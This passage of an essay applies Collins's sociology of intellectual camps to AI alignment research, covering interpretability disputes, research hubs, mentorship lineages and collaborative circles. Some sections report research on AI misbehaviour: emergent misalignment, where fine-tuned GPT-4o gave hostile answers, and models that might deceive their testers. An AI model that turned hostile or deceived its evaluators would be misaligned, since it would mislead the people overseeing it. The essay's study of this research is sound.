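Many other researchers kept working on sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies, many published after DeepMind changed its priorities. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that autoencoders may be poor at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. If so, the positive and negative results are compatible. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features,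 and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

### Why a shared benchmark has not settled the matter

Researchers compare autoencoders on a standard set of tests called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its quality measures and recommended dropping two. At some settings, autoencoders that Chanin trained for longer scored worse on these two measures.

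Chanin also compared four similar autoencoder designs, training each three times from different random starting points. On several measures, a different design scored best in each round. A researcher who ran such a test only once would probably mistake a lucky result for a better design. The most reliable measure used 113 datasets, while an older version used five, so better benchmarks seem possible.

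For now, researchers can modify their technology endlessly, but they often can't tell whether a small modification has improved it. Collins's mechanism depends on modifications that reliably reveal something new.

Better experiments should resolve some of the remaining disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a comparison of two attempts to control the language a model answers in. A simple adjustment to the raw activations scored 84.5, while the version that used an autoencoder scored 42.3. But the two versions also altered different layers of the model, so the comparison doesn't show that the autoencoder caused the lower score. Someone could repeat the experiment with both versions altering the same layers.

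The dispute over DeepMind's new direction will be harder to settle. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* complains that researchers who pursue both understanding and good scores end up favoring the scores. Someone who holds this view can accept every number that Smith and colleagues reported, because the disagreement is about what counts as a significant contribution. Collins expects scientists in a rapid-discovery field to agree on that.

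### Emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment fits Collins's description better. In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, in which they retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The effect went away when the examples included a request for insecure code for a security class.

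In June, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to compare a model before and after this kind of retraining. Their paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reports a feature associated with toxic characters that strongly controlled the effect. The method that DeepMind had made a lower priority in March thus helped explain a phenomenon first reported in February. As Peng and colleagues would predict, it helped by finding something nobody had specified beforehand.

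By the end of November, the Shallow Review catalogue listed 17 outputs on emergent misalignment. It listed four more under a separate entry for inoculation prompting, a possible remedy. Developers who use it explicitly ask for the mild misbehaviour during training, which makes the model less likely to misbehave in other ways later.

The research technology here is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It is cheap, and researchers can keep changing the examples to see what new behaviour appears. They mostly built on the original finding and spent little time disputing whether it was real. Still, 17 outputs in nine months is weak evidence that the topic will last, because many researchers may simply have had the right equipment ready.

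### Why disputes persist in agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations look for precise definitions of ideas such as agency, optimisation and decision-making that might help align a superintelligence. They work mainly with concepts and proofs, but this alone does not explain their slow progress towards agreement, because Collins counts mathematics among the fields with priority disputes and treats new notation as a technology of discovery.

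A proof cannot show that its definitions fit the world. Two researchers can agree that a theorem follows from a definition of an agent but disagree about whether any real AI system will meet that definition, and proving another theorem won't narrow that disagreement.

People in the field also disagree about who is working on the problem. *PSA*, a forum post, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, and listed the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals as exceptions. One commenter said that probably a few hundred people do direct alignment work. The two differed mostly over whether research on current models, such as making them more honest, counts as alignment. *PSA* later called its original title unnecessarily provocative.

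Another commenter thought theoretical alignment was in a slump. Five years earlier, people had assumed that building general intelligence would require a deep theory of intelligence, which might also explain how to steer it. Developers then made rapid progress by trial and error, without such a theory. A defender of the Alignment Research Center replied that its theoretical methods should apply to language models, and that many theorists had long believed such models could scale to general intelligence. The defender quoted their own writing from ten years earlier as evidence.

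Someone else claimed that Anthropic's work on emotions in its models had confirmed their old proposal that love would be a useful motive for AI. These resemble priority claims, but without an agreed test of which ideas were right, nobody earns credit for them outside their own circle.

The discussion then turned to whether sciences usually begin with theory or with trial and error. Commenters argued about general relativity, the first nuclear reactors, and how much of a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar comes from its shape. Of these examples, general relativity best supports starting with theory. Einstein reached his field equations in 1915 largely by reasoning from principles, and physicists did not detect the gravitational waves the theory predicted until 2015. But he could check the theory almost immediately against a known anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and agent foundations has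 no comparable measurement to explain.

### Testing methods for systems that do not exist yet

Theorists have a good reply to the complaint that they make slow progress. They want to know whether a method will hold for systems smarter than people, and nobody can test this directly until such systems exist. One commenter on *PSA* admitted that theory has a poor record when nobody can test it and probably wouldn't work here. The commenter still preferred it to experimenting on a misaligned superintelligence, expecting such an experiment to kill everyone.

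Other theorists argue that people who work on current models will naturally choose techniques that depend on the model being weak. If so, the speed of interpretability research is a poor reason to favour it, because researchers may be agreeing quickly about an easier problem.

People who study current models reply that they don't need a method that works at every level of intelligence. It may be enough to align the first superintelligent systems, if those systems have time to help align their successors. These researchers also expect some lessons from current models to apply to later ones, such as how training a model to be honest in one setting affects its honesty in others.

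Researchers can test part of this reply by developing a method on one generation of models and applying it unchanged to the next. A method that fails on slightly more capable models is unlikely to work on much more capable ones. Success is weaker evidence, because a method might keep working until models can deceive the people testing them, and then fail without warning.

Current models are therefore better for ruling methods out than for showing that any method is safe. That makes work on them worthwhile, but it doesn't make agent foundations unnecessary. Collins's theory suggests that ambitious researchers will leave agent foundations anyway, since they can make discoveries faster elsewhere, so we would expect the slump in that field whether or not its theorists are right.

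### AI agents as research technology

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, are making some of this research much faster. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, tests models on tasks that are mostly in software. In March 2025 it reported that the best model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that this task length had doubled about every seven months over six years.

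AI agents may be worse at having new ideas than at carrying out long tasks. If they mostly reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, they will speed up work within established approaches more than they help start new ones.

AI agents still fit Collins's idea of a research technology fairly well, since people can keep improving them and use them to run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for. But they help most where a computer can check the answer. A researcher training 100 autoencoders will benefit more than one trying to define agency, so interpretability will probably pull further ahead of agent foundations.

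Whether faster experiments lead to agreement depends on how good the tests are. Suppose an agent trains 100 equally good autoencoders and scores each once. On one of the measures that Chanin recommended dropping, repeated scores for a single autoencoder averaged 0.351, with a standard deviation of 0.022. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 100 will typically beat the average by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.055. This apparent 16% improvement would be entirely luck. On the most reliable measure, the same calculation gives an apparent improvement of less than 1%.

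With poor tests, agents could therefore produce many false discoveries, each with a confident write-up. Researchers, whose attention is already scarce, would have to read and check them. If agents increase the number of papers faster than researchers improve the tests, people will probably rely more on names they already know, as Chu and Evans would predict. That would help the established camps and make it harder for a new one to get noticed.

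## What in-person research hubs do for a camp

Many alignment researchers personally know the established researchers in their field, because much of the field works in a few buildings in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. Collins would expect this to matter, because he thinks intellectuals get the confidence to pursue an idea for years largely from meeting other people who care about it, and that people far from those meetings struggle to keep up.

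### How meetings give people confidence

*From interaction to identification*, a study of Ultimate Frisbee clubs, explains that Collins's interaction ritual requires people to be in the same place, with some barrier separating them from outsiders, as well as a shared focus and mood. A successful ritual leaves them with solidarity, symbols, emotional energy and a sense of right and wrong.

A weekly seminar in a shared research office could have all four ingredients. Only members have a key, everyone follows the speaker's argument, and excitement or alarm spreads as people notice it in each other. A term the speaker coined may later become a sign of membership. Someone who makes fun of the term will then seem disloyal as well as mistaken, which may be one reason technical criticism from outsiders sometimes makes members angry.

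The excitement soon passes. *Emotional processes, collective behavior, and social movements*, a review of research on mass gatherings, explains that rituals charge a group's symbols with feeling and that later rituals can recharge them. On this account, a single retreat won't do much for a camp unless its members keep meeting.

Collins uses chains of meetings to explain why some thinkers are so prolific. A young researcher who is well received at one meeting goes into the next with more confidence, speaks up sooner and learns which arguments are about to matter. In his 2002 essay, Collins says that people who find a place at the centre of attention typically work enormously hard, while people whom nobody notices lose heart and care less about their work. Some of those who go unnoticed started from equally good positions. Martin Heidegger and Nikolai Hartmann were both rising young philosophers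 in junior posts at Marburg in the early 1920s, but Heidegger got most of the fame. Emotional energy might explain the difference, but nobody measured how confident either man felt, and Heidegger may just have had ideas that other philosophers found more interesting.

### Scientists on islands

In a 2012 paper, John Parker and Edward Hackett looked for these rituals in a present-day group of scientists, the Resilience Alliance. The group developed the ecologist C. S. Holling's theory of resilience, which concerns how much disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it shifts into a different state. Members met for short, intense periods in remote places, often islands. Parker and Hackett argued that the emotions these meetings produced helped members have new ideas and persist when other scientists doubted them. But they also found that the group's closeness made scepticism more likely and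 harder to deal with.

Parker (2025) drew on fifteen years of fieldwork with the group for his book *Island Time*, which stresses faith, solidarity, fun and periods of complete absorption. Holling had worked to produce these conditions. According to Parker's chapter *Case Study and Methods* (2025), Holling had refined his techniques for creative group work in earlier collaborations and continued to use them in the Alliance. The group ran into trouble when its members, who were close friends, tried to turn it into a formal organisation. Parker's chapter *Collapse* (2025) describes how they became polarised over the group's future, found it harder to make decisions together and eventually chose to disband.

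Short meetings may be enough to produce some of the same effects among strangers. *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes synthesis centres, which bring together about five to fifteen experts from different fields and isolate them for several days. Hackett, Parker and colleagues say these groups do in days what takes other groups months or years, and they credit solidarity and emotional energy with overcoming members' initial reluctance to work across disciplines.

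This is good evidence that scientists have the experiences Collins describes, but weaker evidence that those experiences cause discoveries. Parker followed one successful group and had no comparable group that met in ordinary hotels. The group's leaders also asked him for advice, which influenced their decisions. Synthesis centres choose people with complementary data and expertise, who might get a lot done in a quiet room even if they disliked each other.

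### Energy or information?

Meeting in person also has the more ordinary benefit of helping people find out what others know. Some of the best evidence comes from the removal of asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris. The work forced laboratories to move, and who ended up next to whom depended more on the available space than on the scientists' preferences. Christian Catalini used the moves to compare pairs of laboratories in a 2018 study. *Proximity Matters* (2024), a study of collaboration in AI research, reports his main result, that sharing a location raised the chance of publishing together 3.5 times.

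Two of Catalini's other findings fit an explanation based on information better than one based on emotional energy. The effect came mostly from pairs of laboratories that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Laboratories that moved apart again were no less likely to collaborate afterwards. If their joint work had depended on regularly renewed emotional energy, it should have declined once they stopped running into each other, although they could still arrange to meet.

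Catalini also found that neighbouring laboratories became more alike in their topics and in the papers they cited, while laboratories that moved apart diverged. This convergence may matter more for Collins's theory than the number of joint papers, because two camps that share a building for long enough might merge.

Studies of remote work have far more data but less control over who works with whom. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022) covers about 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications, and finds that teams spread across cities are less likely to make breakthroughs. It also finds that the same people are more likely to help conceive a project when they work on site, and tend to do technical work on existing ideas when they work remotely. Because this compares the same people in both settings, the difference is unlikely to arise simply because less original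 researchers prefer remote work. But people may wait until an idea is settled before they bring in a distant colleague, in which case distance didn't make the work less original.

*Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021) asked authors how much the papers they cited had influenced them. Papers from an author's own institution had more influence than papers from elsewhere, especially when they were on a very different subject from the author's own work. The paper also cites a study of tens of thousands of employees at a technology company, which found that remote work during the pandemic reduced connections between its different parts. Both results suggest that a hub is most useful when its members don't already know and agree with each other's work.

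*Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic* sorts the uses of face-to-face meetings into six groups, using a questionnaire from April 2020 and earlier fieldwork. Scientists mostly talk about the practical uses and rarely mention the more abstract ones, which sociologists are most likely to stress. Collins could reply that a ritual can work without anyone noticing it. That is plausible, but it means we can't test his claim just by asking people why they go to conferences.

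An AI safety hub could run a more direct test by assigning some new members to a weekly seminar with people whose work they already know well, and introducing others to people whose work they don't know. If the introductions help and the seminar doesn't, the hub is mainly a way to exchange information. If the people in the seminar work harder and stay in the field longer without learning much, Collins has a better case.

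### The AI safety hubs

Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley, belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong. It mainly hosts conferences and residencies. Organisers choose who attends some events, and anyone can buy a ticket to others. Constellation, also in Berkeley, is more like a research institute. People from several safety organisations work there side by side, and it selects fellows and visiting researchers to join them. FAR.Labs, another Berkeley hub, is a shared office run by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does its own technical research. Researchers apply to become members. The London Initiative for Safe AI opened in 2023 and has housed training programmes for newcomers and research organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

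The three shared offices provide physical presence and a barrier to outsiders every working day. Lighthaven provides them for short periods at a time, more like the Resilience Alliance's islands.

People in these hubs also see each other outside work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, and that Bay Area researchers commonly have close friends and partners in their own office or at an AI company. Transformer is part of this world too, since Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

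### Centres and fortresses

Collins thinks places where intellectuals gather can have opposite effects on how they treat their rivals. In a cosmopolitan centre, several rival networks meet, and people learn to argue politely. Athens became one in the time of Socrates, when philosophical networks from Ionia and the Greek colonies in Italy came together there. In Song China, the political opponents Wang Anshi and Su Shi visited each other in retirement to paint and write poetry. Collins says philosophers have been most innovative when rival networks met.

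An intellectual fortress has one faction inside and its enemies outside. Collins argues that whether a faction forms a fortress depends largely on whether it needs the same supporters as its rivals. In Islamic Spain, Muslim and Jewish scholars both made their living as officials at a network of small courts and often moved between them. No faction could manage without the others' patrons. In Baghdad, by contrast, the teachers of hadith controlled careers in law and could ignore the rationalists at the caliph's court. Collins says that members of a fortress become more hostile to outsiders as it becomes more secure and isolated.

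A camp needs its own meeting places and money to survive a rival's disapproval, but Collins expects a camp that has them to close itself off.

Constellation and the London office mix people from different employers, including some who compete for the same staff and grants. But most of these people come from the network around Coefficient Giving, so they may share a view of the problem even when they work on different agendas. A commenter on the 2026 survey of safety leaders complained of something similar.

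Lighthaven is harder to classify because it can apparently be a fortress for most of the year and a cosmopolitan centre for a weekend. Lightcone has raised money from other donors since Open Philanthropy stopped funding it, and its head, Oliver Habryka, has openly opposed the effective altruism community. Collins would expect separate money and open hostility in a fortress, though the hostility may have come first. But Lighthaven has also hosted the Curve, a conference that invites people who disagree sharply about the risks of AI.

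An organiser who wants to know which kind of hub they are running could look for these signs:

| What to check | Signs of a centre | Signs of a fortress |
|---|---|---|
| Members | People from at least two rival camps | One camp and its trainees |
| Admission | Some newcomers whom nobody inside knew | Mostly friends of existing members |
| Money | Rival camps depend on the same funds | One camp could pay for everything |
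| Movement | People often leave for other hubs and come back | People stay, or leave and lose touch |
| Talk about opponents | Members can state an opponent's argument fairly | Members repeat stock insults |
| Criticism | Outside critics read drafts | Only colleagues read drafts |

A hub's membership list can overstate how much rival camps mix, because rivals in the same building may never speak to each other. Suppose a hub has 80 members from one camp and 20 from another. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of members, 1,600 (80 × 20), or about 32%, include someone from each camp. If people chose lunch companions at random, about a third of lunches for two would therefore be mixed. If an organiser finds that only 5% are, the two camps are mostly eating separately.

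### Is the field too insular?

A close community can move quickly because its members trust each other. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to consider applicants he already knew. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out that publishing at even the fastest conferences takes about three months, which is a long time in a fast-changing field. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have good reason to care about such delays.

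The hubs and forums also gave alignment researchers somewhere to meet when few others took them seriously. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe"; a camp that waited for their approval might have found no recruits.

Transformer argues that this closeness now encourages groupthink and lets a few ideas dominate the field. Its main example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study natural language processing complain that newcomers to the subject ignore mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods. In 2023 Krueger listed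 the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places, including that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

Interpretability is only a partly convincing example, because the DeepMind team that made sparse autoencoders a lower priority belonged to the same community and did so after its own tests went badly. Insiders can correct each other's mistakes when they know how to test for them, but they are less likely to question an assumption that everyone in the building shares. A paper quoted in Transformer warns that a small set of overlapping authors has written most of the claims about AI scheming, and that they may over-interpret what they see, as researchers who taught language to apes did 50 years ago.

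Insiders may also keep their doubts to themselves. According to Hackett and colleagues, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom argued in 1965 that scientists conform mainly because of informal exchanges in corridors and offices. In the talk abstract *Emotions in Scientific Work and Scientific Creativity*, Parker (2015) likewise called emotions "agents of social control" in science. A researcher whose friends, landlord and funder all share a view has a lot to lose by attacking it. University researchers face similar pressure, but a chemist who falls out with one department can usually find another with different friends and a different budget.

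Scattering the hubs would deprive camps of the support that meetings provide. Catalini's results suggest a less damaging remedy. If people who have worked near each other can keep collaborating after they move apart, a hub could invite several of its critics for a month or two each year instead of housing them permanently. That might be long enough to form lasting ties but too short for everyone to end up working on the same topics.

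## Who trained whom in alignment research

Members of a research hub meet dozens of colleagues, but a school outlasts its founders only if some of those colleagues become teachers and pupils. Collins found that leading philosophers had typically studied with leading philosophers of the previous generation. The doctrines they learned can't explain their success, because most pupils of famous teachers learn the same doctrines without becoming famous.

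### What pupils take from a teacher

Collins says that successful pupils pick up their teacher's ambition, the teacher's habit of acting as someone at the centre of the argument, and a feel for which questions are opening up. They also meet possible allies and opponents. Alignment researchers call part of this "research taste". The forum post *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes it as the ability to find promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance, and calls it perhaps the most elusive skill to develop.

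The best pupils then have a reason to turn against their teacher, because people who studied with somebody impressive are most at risk of seeming unoriginal. Aristotle, for example, broke with Plato. Pupils of obscure teachers have less to gain from a public break and seldom make one. Pupils tend to attack when they first publish independent work and ease off once they are secure. Late in life, for example, Engels generously credited the German Idealists with preparing the way for Marx and himself.

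Many pupils never break with their teachers. Some become specialists, while others explain the teacher's theory rather than compete with it, as Foucault scholars do. Commentators can become eminent too, especially if they are the first to bring a theory into a new country or discipline. A school depends on the pupils who stay to continue work on its original problem, since its most ambitious members are the most likely to leave. So if a camp's star pupils leave to work on something else, that alone doesn't show the camp is failing.

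### Protégés who changed the subject

Modern data on scientists fit some of this. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who never did but had similar records on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. They then compared the two groups' students, counting a prizewinner's students only if they graduated before the prize.

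The future prizewinners' students were about five times as likely as other students to win prizes themselves. After adjusting for other differences, Ma and colleagues estimated that they were 2.1 times as likely. Students also did better when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues think the mentors passed on tacit knowledge, such as how to choose a problem, which a student can apply to any subject.

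The finding on independence is weaker than it looks because success can also cause independence. A scientist who wins grants can afford to start work on new topics, and one who publishes for 40 years will almost certainly write a smaller share of papers with a former supervisor.

Changing topics soon after training may also be a mistake. Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, studied 239,931 mentor–mentee pairs in the biosciences. Researchers who kept more of their old topics in the first three years of their independent careers later published more in highly cited journals. Keeping old topics became less favourable over longer periods. Keeping old co-authors had the most consistently positive association with output, which suggests that contacts stay useful for longer than topics.

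For a school to last, its pupils must also train pupils. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, counted how many students each of 7,259 mathematicians trained, then compared the real family tree with random versions that shuffled who had taught whom. When mathematicians trained ten or more students, those taught in the first third of the mentor's career went on to train 29% more students than expected, while those taught in the last third trained 31% fewer. Students of mathematicians who trained fewer than three trained 37% more than expected. A teacher who trained many pupils late in their career may therefore leave a weaker lineage than the number of pupils suggests.

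### Do mentors cause success or select for it?

All these patterns could arise because good students find good teachers. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* reports that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates and found that most had chosen their mentors selectively. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either of them won the prize. If talented students can recognise a future prizewinner, matching mentors on their public records won't rule out this explanation.

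Ma and colleagues partly answer this by comparing the students' early careers. The two groups got first jobs at equally ranked universities, and for about ten years the future prizewinners' students averaged fewer citations, 28 a year against 37. Employers, at least, had not noticed that the future prizewinners' students were better. But a student might choose a mentor for an unusual idea that takes a decade to produce results, and first jobs and early citation counts would not show that.

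The Nazi dismissals of 1933 and 1934 provide better evidence. The government expelled about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors, most of them Jewish or of Jewish descent. Some departments, such as Göttingen, lost more than half of their staff, while others lost nobody. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) compares the careers of doctoral students in departments that lost professors with those in departments that did not. The students had not caused the dismissals, and most of the dismissed professors soon emigrated, so they could rarely keep supervising unofficially.

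Waldinger measured a department's quality by its professors' average citations. An increase of one standard deviation raised a student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points and added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11 per student. So good teachers cause some of their pupils' success. We can't tell from this result whether they do it through ambition, skill or letters of recommendation, or whether the pupils carry on their teachers' ideas.

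Two studies from 2026 come closer to showing what students take from their supervisors. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, found that scientists resemble their supervisors in how readily they move into new fields, though less so when the supervisor was well into a career. *Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy* (2026) found that researchers, mostly mathematicians, write like their advisers and like their advisers' other students, even ones they may never have met. The resemblance to the adviser fades over a career, which the paper attributes to the adviser's influence wearing off. But ordinary drift would also make two people's writing less alike if they had only started out similar. Selection could explain much of the first result too, since a student who likes changing fields will probably avoid a supervisor with a narrow specialty.

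### How to draw a lineage

A lineage should include only documented ties, such as a thesis, a job or a place on a fellowship. Each tie needs a label giving its type, because a doctorate takes years and a fellowship may last 12 weeks. The shorter tie isn't always the weaker one. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more than graduate supervisors to the success of 18,856 biomedical researchers. An alignment researcher with a physics doctorate may likewise have benefited more from a later mentor in alignment than from their doctoral supervisor.

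Co-authorship is the least informative tie about who trained whom. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists a 35-author paper on detecting a model's hidden objectives. Those 35 people form 595 pairs of co-authors, few of which can be teacher and pupil.

The observer then has to compare the problem the teacher was working on at the time with the problem the pupil was working on some years later. The table does this for three chains, which begin with Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center; Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic; and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

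| Teacher | Pupil | Tie | What happened to the teacher's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Evan Hubinger | Research at OpenAI | Narrowed to models that only pretend to share their developers' goals |
| Evan Hubinger | Johannes Treutlein | Fellowship | Kept |
| Evan Hubinger | Marius Hobbhahn | Fellowship | Kept, but with tests of existing models |
| Evan Hubinger | Jesse Hoogland | Fellowship | Left for the study of how models develop during training |
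| Chris Olah | Neel Nanda | Job at Anthropic | Kept, then scaled back in 2025 |
| Neel Nanda | Joseph Bloom | Fellowship | Kept |
| Joseph Bloom | David Chanin | Training programme | Kept, with more attention to the method's flaws |
| Stuart Russell | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctorate | Kept |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Stephen Casper | Doctorate | Left for attacks on models and ways to audit them |

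The fellowships in the table are all from MATS, a 12-week programme in Berkeley and London. The details come from its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Treutlein wrote a paper with Hubinger, began a doctorate at Russell's centre and then joined Anthropic, where Hubinger also works. Hoogland joined a group on deceptive AI, became interested in how models change during training and now runs Timaeus, which studies this.

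Hubinger had two sets of teachers. He worked with Christiano and was also a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders thought alignment was much harder than Christiano did. Collins would expect this early contact with opposing views to help him.

The Olah chain is the longest, with four people, but it formed in only about three years. Nanda worked for Olah from 2021, Bloom was Nanda's fellow in early 2024, and by that autumn Chanin and Bloom had published a paper on a defect in sparse autoencoders. Chanin later audited the benchmarks for the same method. The four people don't count as four of Collins's generations, and all of them are still active.

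None of the pupils in the table seems to have become known by denouncing a teacher. Perhaps they didn't have to, because a growing field with many unsolved problems lets pupils work on different ones from their teachers. Nanda's move away from full reverse-engineering looks most like the break Collins predicts, since he was the best-known pupil of a famous teacher. But it followed a series of disappointing experiments, which can explain it without a wish for independence.

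A pupil can also give up a teacher's line of research without leaving the teacher's camp. Thomas Larsen studied with the theorist John Wentworth and with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Larsen also worked. He then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. A chart of research topics would show him leaving his teachers' work, although he was still acting on much the same view of the danger from AI.

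### Do short fellowships start new agendas?

MATS has trained 631 researchers since late 2021. It reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. It also reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and that around 100 mentors took about 120 of them. Few doctoral students have a supervisor with so few other students, though doctoral supervision lasts much longer.

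Most of the MATS admissions procedure favours existing agendas. People apply to a "stream", a group led by one or more mentors with a shared agenda, and the mentors rank the applicants. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that references from AI safety organisations predict these rankings better than other references do. The people who get in therefore often have contacts already. Fellows later work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, all of which also supply mentors.

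MATS also decides which teachers get pupils. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked for 223 scholars, and the programme had about 80 places. MATS says it wanted to choose using expert opinion about each research direction, from a range of perspectives. That may well be the best method available, but a position that most experts think hopeless will struggle to get pupils, however good its teachers are. MATS found that 52% of scholars' presentations the previous winter featured interpretability. The programme has since broadened and now has seven tracks, including theory, policy and founding new organisations.

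However, about 10% of alumni have co-founded an organisation or research team, and MATS counts more than 30 such ventures. It also says that fellows helped develop sparse autoencoders, emergent misalignment, inoculation prompting and other agendas. Those fellows may have been carrying out a mentor's idea, so the list doesn't show how many agendas began with a fellow. Hoogland is a clear case of a fellow who arrived to work on one problem and left with another. This evidence suggests that fellowships mostly supply researchers to existing agendas, and that a small minority of fellows start something new.

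In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni, 32 credited the programme with greater research or technical skill, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. The survey put taste and technique in one category, so it can't show whether fellows acquired what Collins thinks matters most. Successful alumni were also more likely to reply.

With so many applicants for each place, selection could account for much of the alumni's success. Each mentor ranks applicants, and those just below the cut go on a waiting list, so MATS could estimate the effect of selection by comparing the last people admitted with the first people left out. If the fellows are doing no better five years later, the programme mainly picks talent. If they are doing no better but only they work on the mentor's problem, the programme is reproducing agendas without making anyone more successful.

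### Where a family tree misleads

Many people came to alignment through Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essays, and some of them changed careers without ever meeting him. Counting these readers in his lineage would make it enormous and hide Collins's question of whether reading can replace personal contact. An observer should record readers separately from pupils and compare how long each group stays in the field. If readers stay as long as pupils do, Collins has overrated the importance of meeting in person.

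Some pupils choose a mentor for the money. MATS pays fellows $1,250 a week and adds $2,000 a week for computing, and a fellow may take whichever mentor's stream has a place. Until the funding ends, the tie is weak evidence that the pupil shares the mentor's convictions. A lineage can also end because a convinced pupil has to earn a living elsewhere. Among scholars on a 2024 extension of the programme, MATS found that 17% had no employment that December.

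Hindsight bias is harder to correct. Most of the evidence for the fellowship ties comes from a MATS page that profiles 13 of 631 people, and MATS chose those 13 to attract applicants. Four of them name Hubinger as their mentor, which may mean that he is an exceptional teacher or only that MATS found his fellows useful for recruitment. The table also leaves out pupils who gave up, as histories of philosophy tend to. A fairer test would follow everyone in a single cohort, such as winter 2023–24, and count how many in 2029 still work on their mentor's problem and how many have pupils of their own.

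## How small founding groups form, work and break up

Somebody has to work out a position before teachers can pass it on to pupils. In *Collaborative Circles* (2001), the American sociologist Michael Farrell argued that small groups of friends often do this. He studied six such groups: the French Impressionists; the Inklings, who gathered around J. R. R. Tolkien and C. S. Lewis at Oxford; the Fugitive poets of Nashville; the novelists around Joseph Conrad at Rye; Sigmund Freud and his early associates; and the Ultras, who campaigned for women's rights in nineteenth-century America.

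Collins connects eminent thinkers to eminent teachers, while Farrell's circles consist of peers who dislike the authorities in their field. Both accounts can be true of the same people. The first Impressionists, for example, met as pupils in a teacher's studio, then turned against what he taught.

### The Impressionists, stage by stage

Phillips and Farrell list seven stages in a group's life: formation, rebellion, quest, creative work, collective action, separation and reunion. Their *Collaborative Circles* is a review of the book of that name, printed with an extract from it.

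The Impressionists' circle began to form in Paris in 1862, when Frédéric Bazille and Auguste Renoir became friends at Charles Gleyre's studio. Bazille persuaded Alfred Sisley to enrol. Claude Monet came last, after his father refused to support him unless he studied with a proper teacher. Oddly Influenced, a podcast that applies ideas from other fields to software, retells this story from Farrell's book in its episode *Collaborative Circles, part 1*.

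In the rebellion stage, members agree on what they reject long before they agree on what they want. The four disliked the classical scenes favoured by the Salon, the state-sponsored exhibition that could make or ruin a painter's career. The Impressionists swapped stories about the Salon jury's outrageous decisions, and Gleyre became a more immediate target because he criticised their own paintings.

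During the quest, members try to agree on what good work is, which subjects deserve attention and how to approach them. The Impressionists argued about these questions in a café on Thursday nights. Monet recalled leaving with enough enthusiasm to last for weeks, which is very close to what Collins means by emotional energy.

Monet and Renoir did the main creative work in the summer of 1869, when they painted side by side at a riverside resort west of Paris. They found that short, quick strokes of unmixed, contrasting colours could show light moving on water, and they took the technique back to the rest of the group.

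Collective action began in 1874 with the first of eight exhibitions outside the Salon. Bazille had died in the Franco-Prussian War four years earlier. Separation followed quickly. In 1877 Edgar Degas introduced a rule that exhibitors could not also show at the Salon, and several painters went back to it. De Strooper and Dekker (2023), in *Why the Impressionists did not create Impressionism*, found that Monet took part in only five of the eight exhibitions and Renoir and Sisley in four each, while Camille Pissarro was the only artist in all eight. In the early 1890s, some of the old friends met again for monthly dinners at the Café Riche. This was a typical reunion in Farrell's sense, friendly but much less intense than the group's earlier years.

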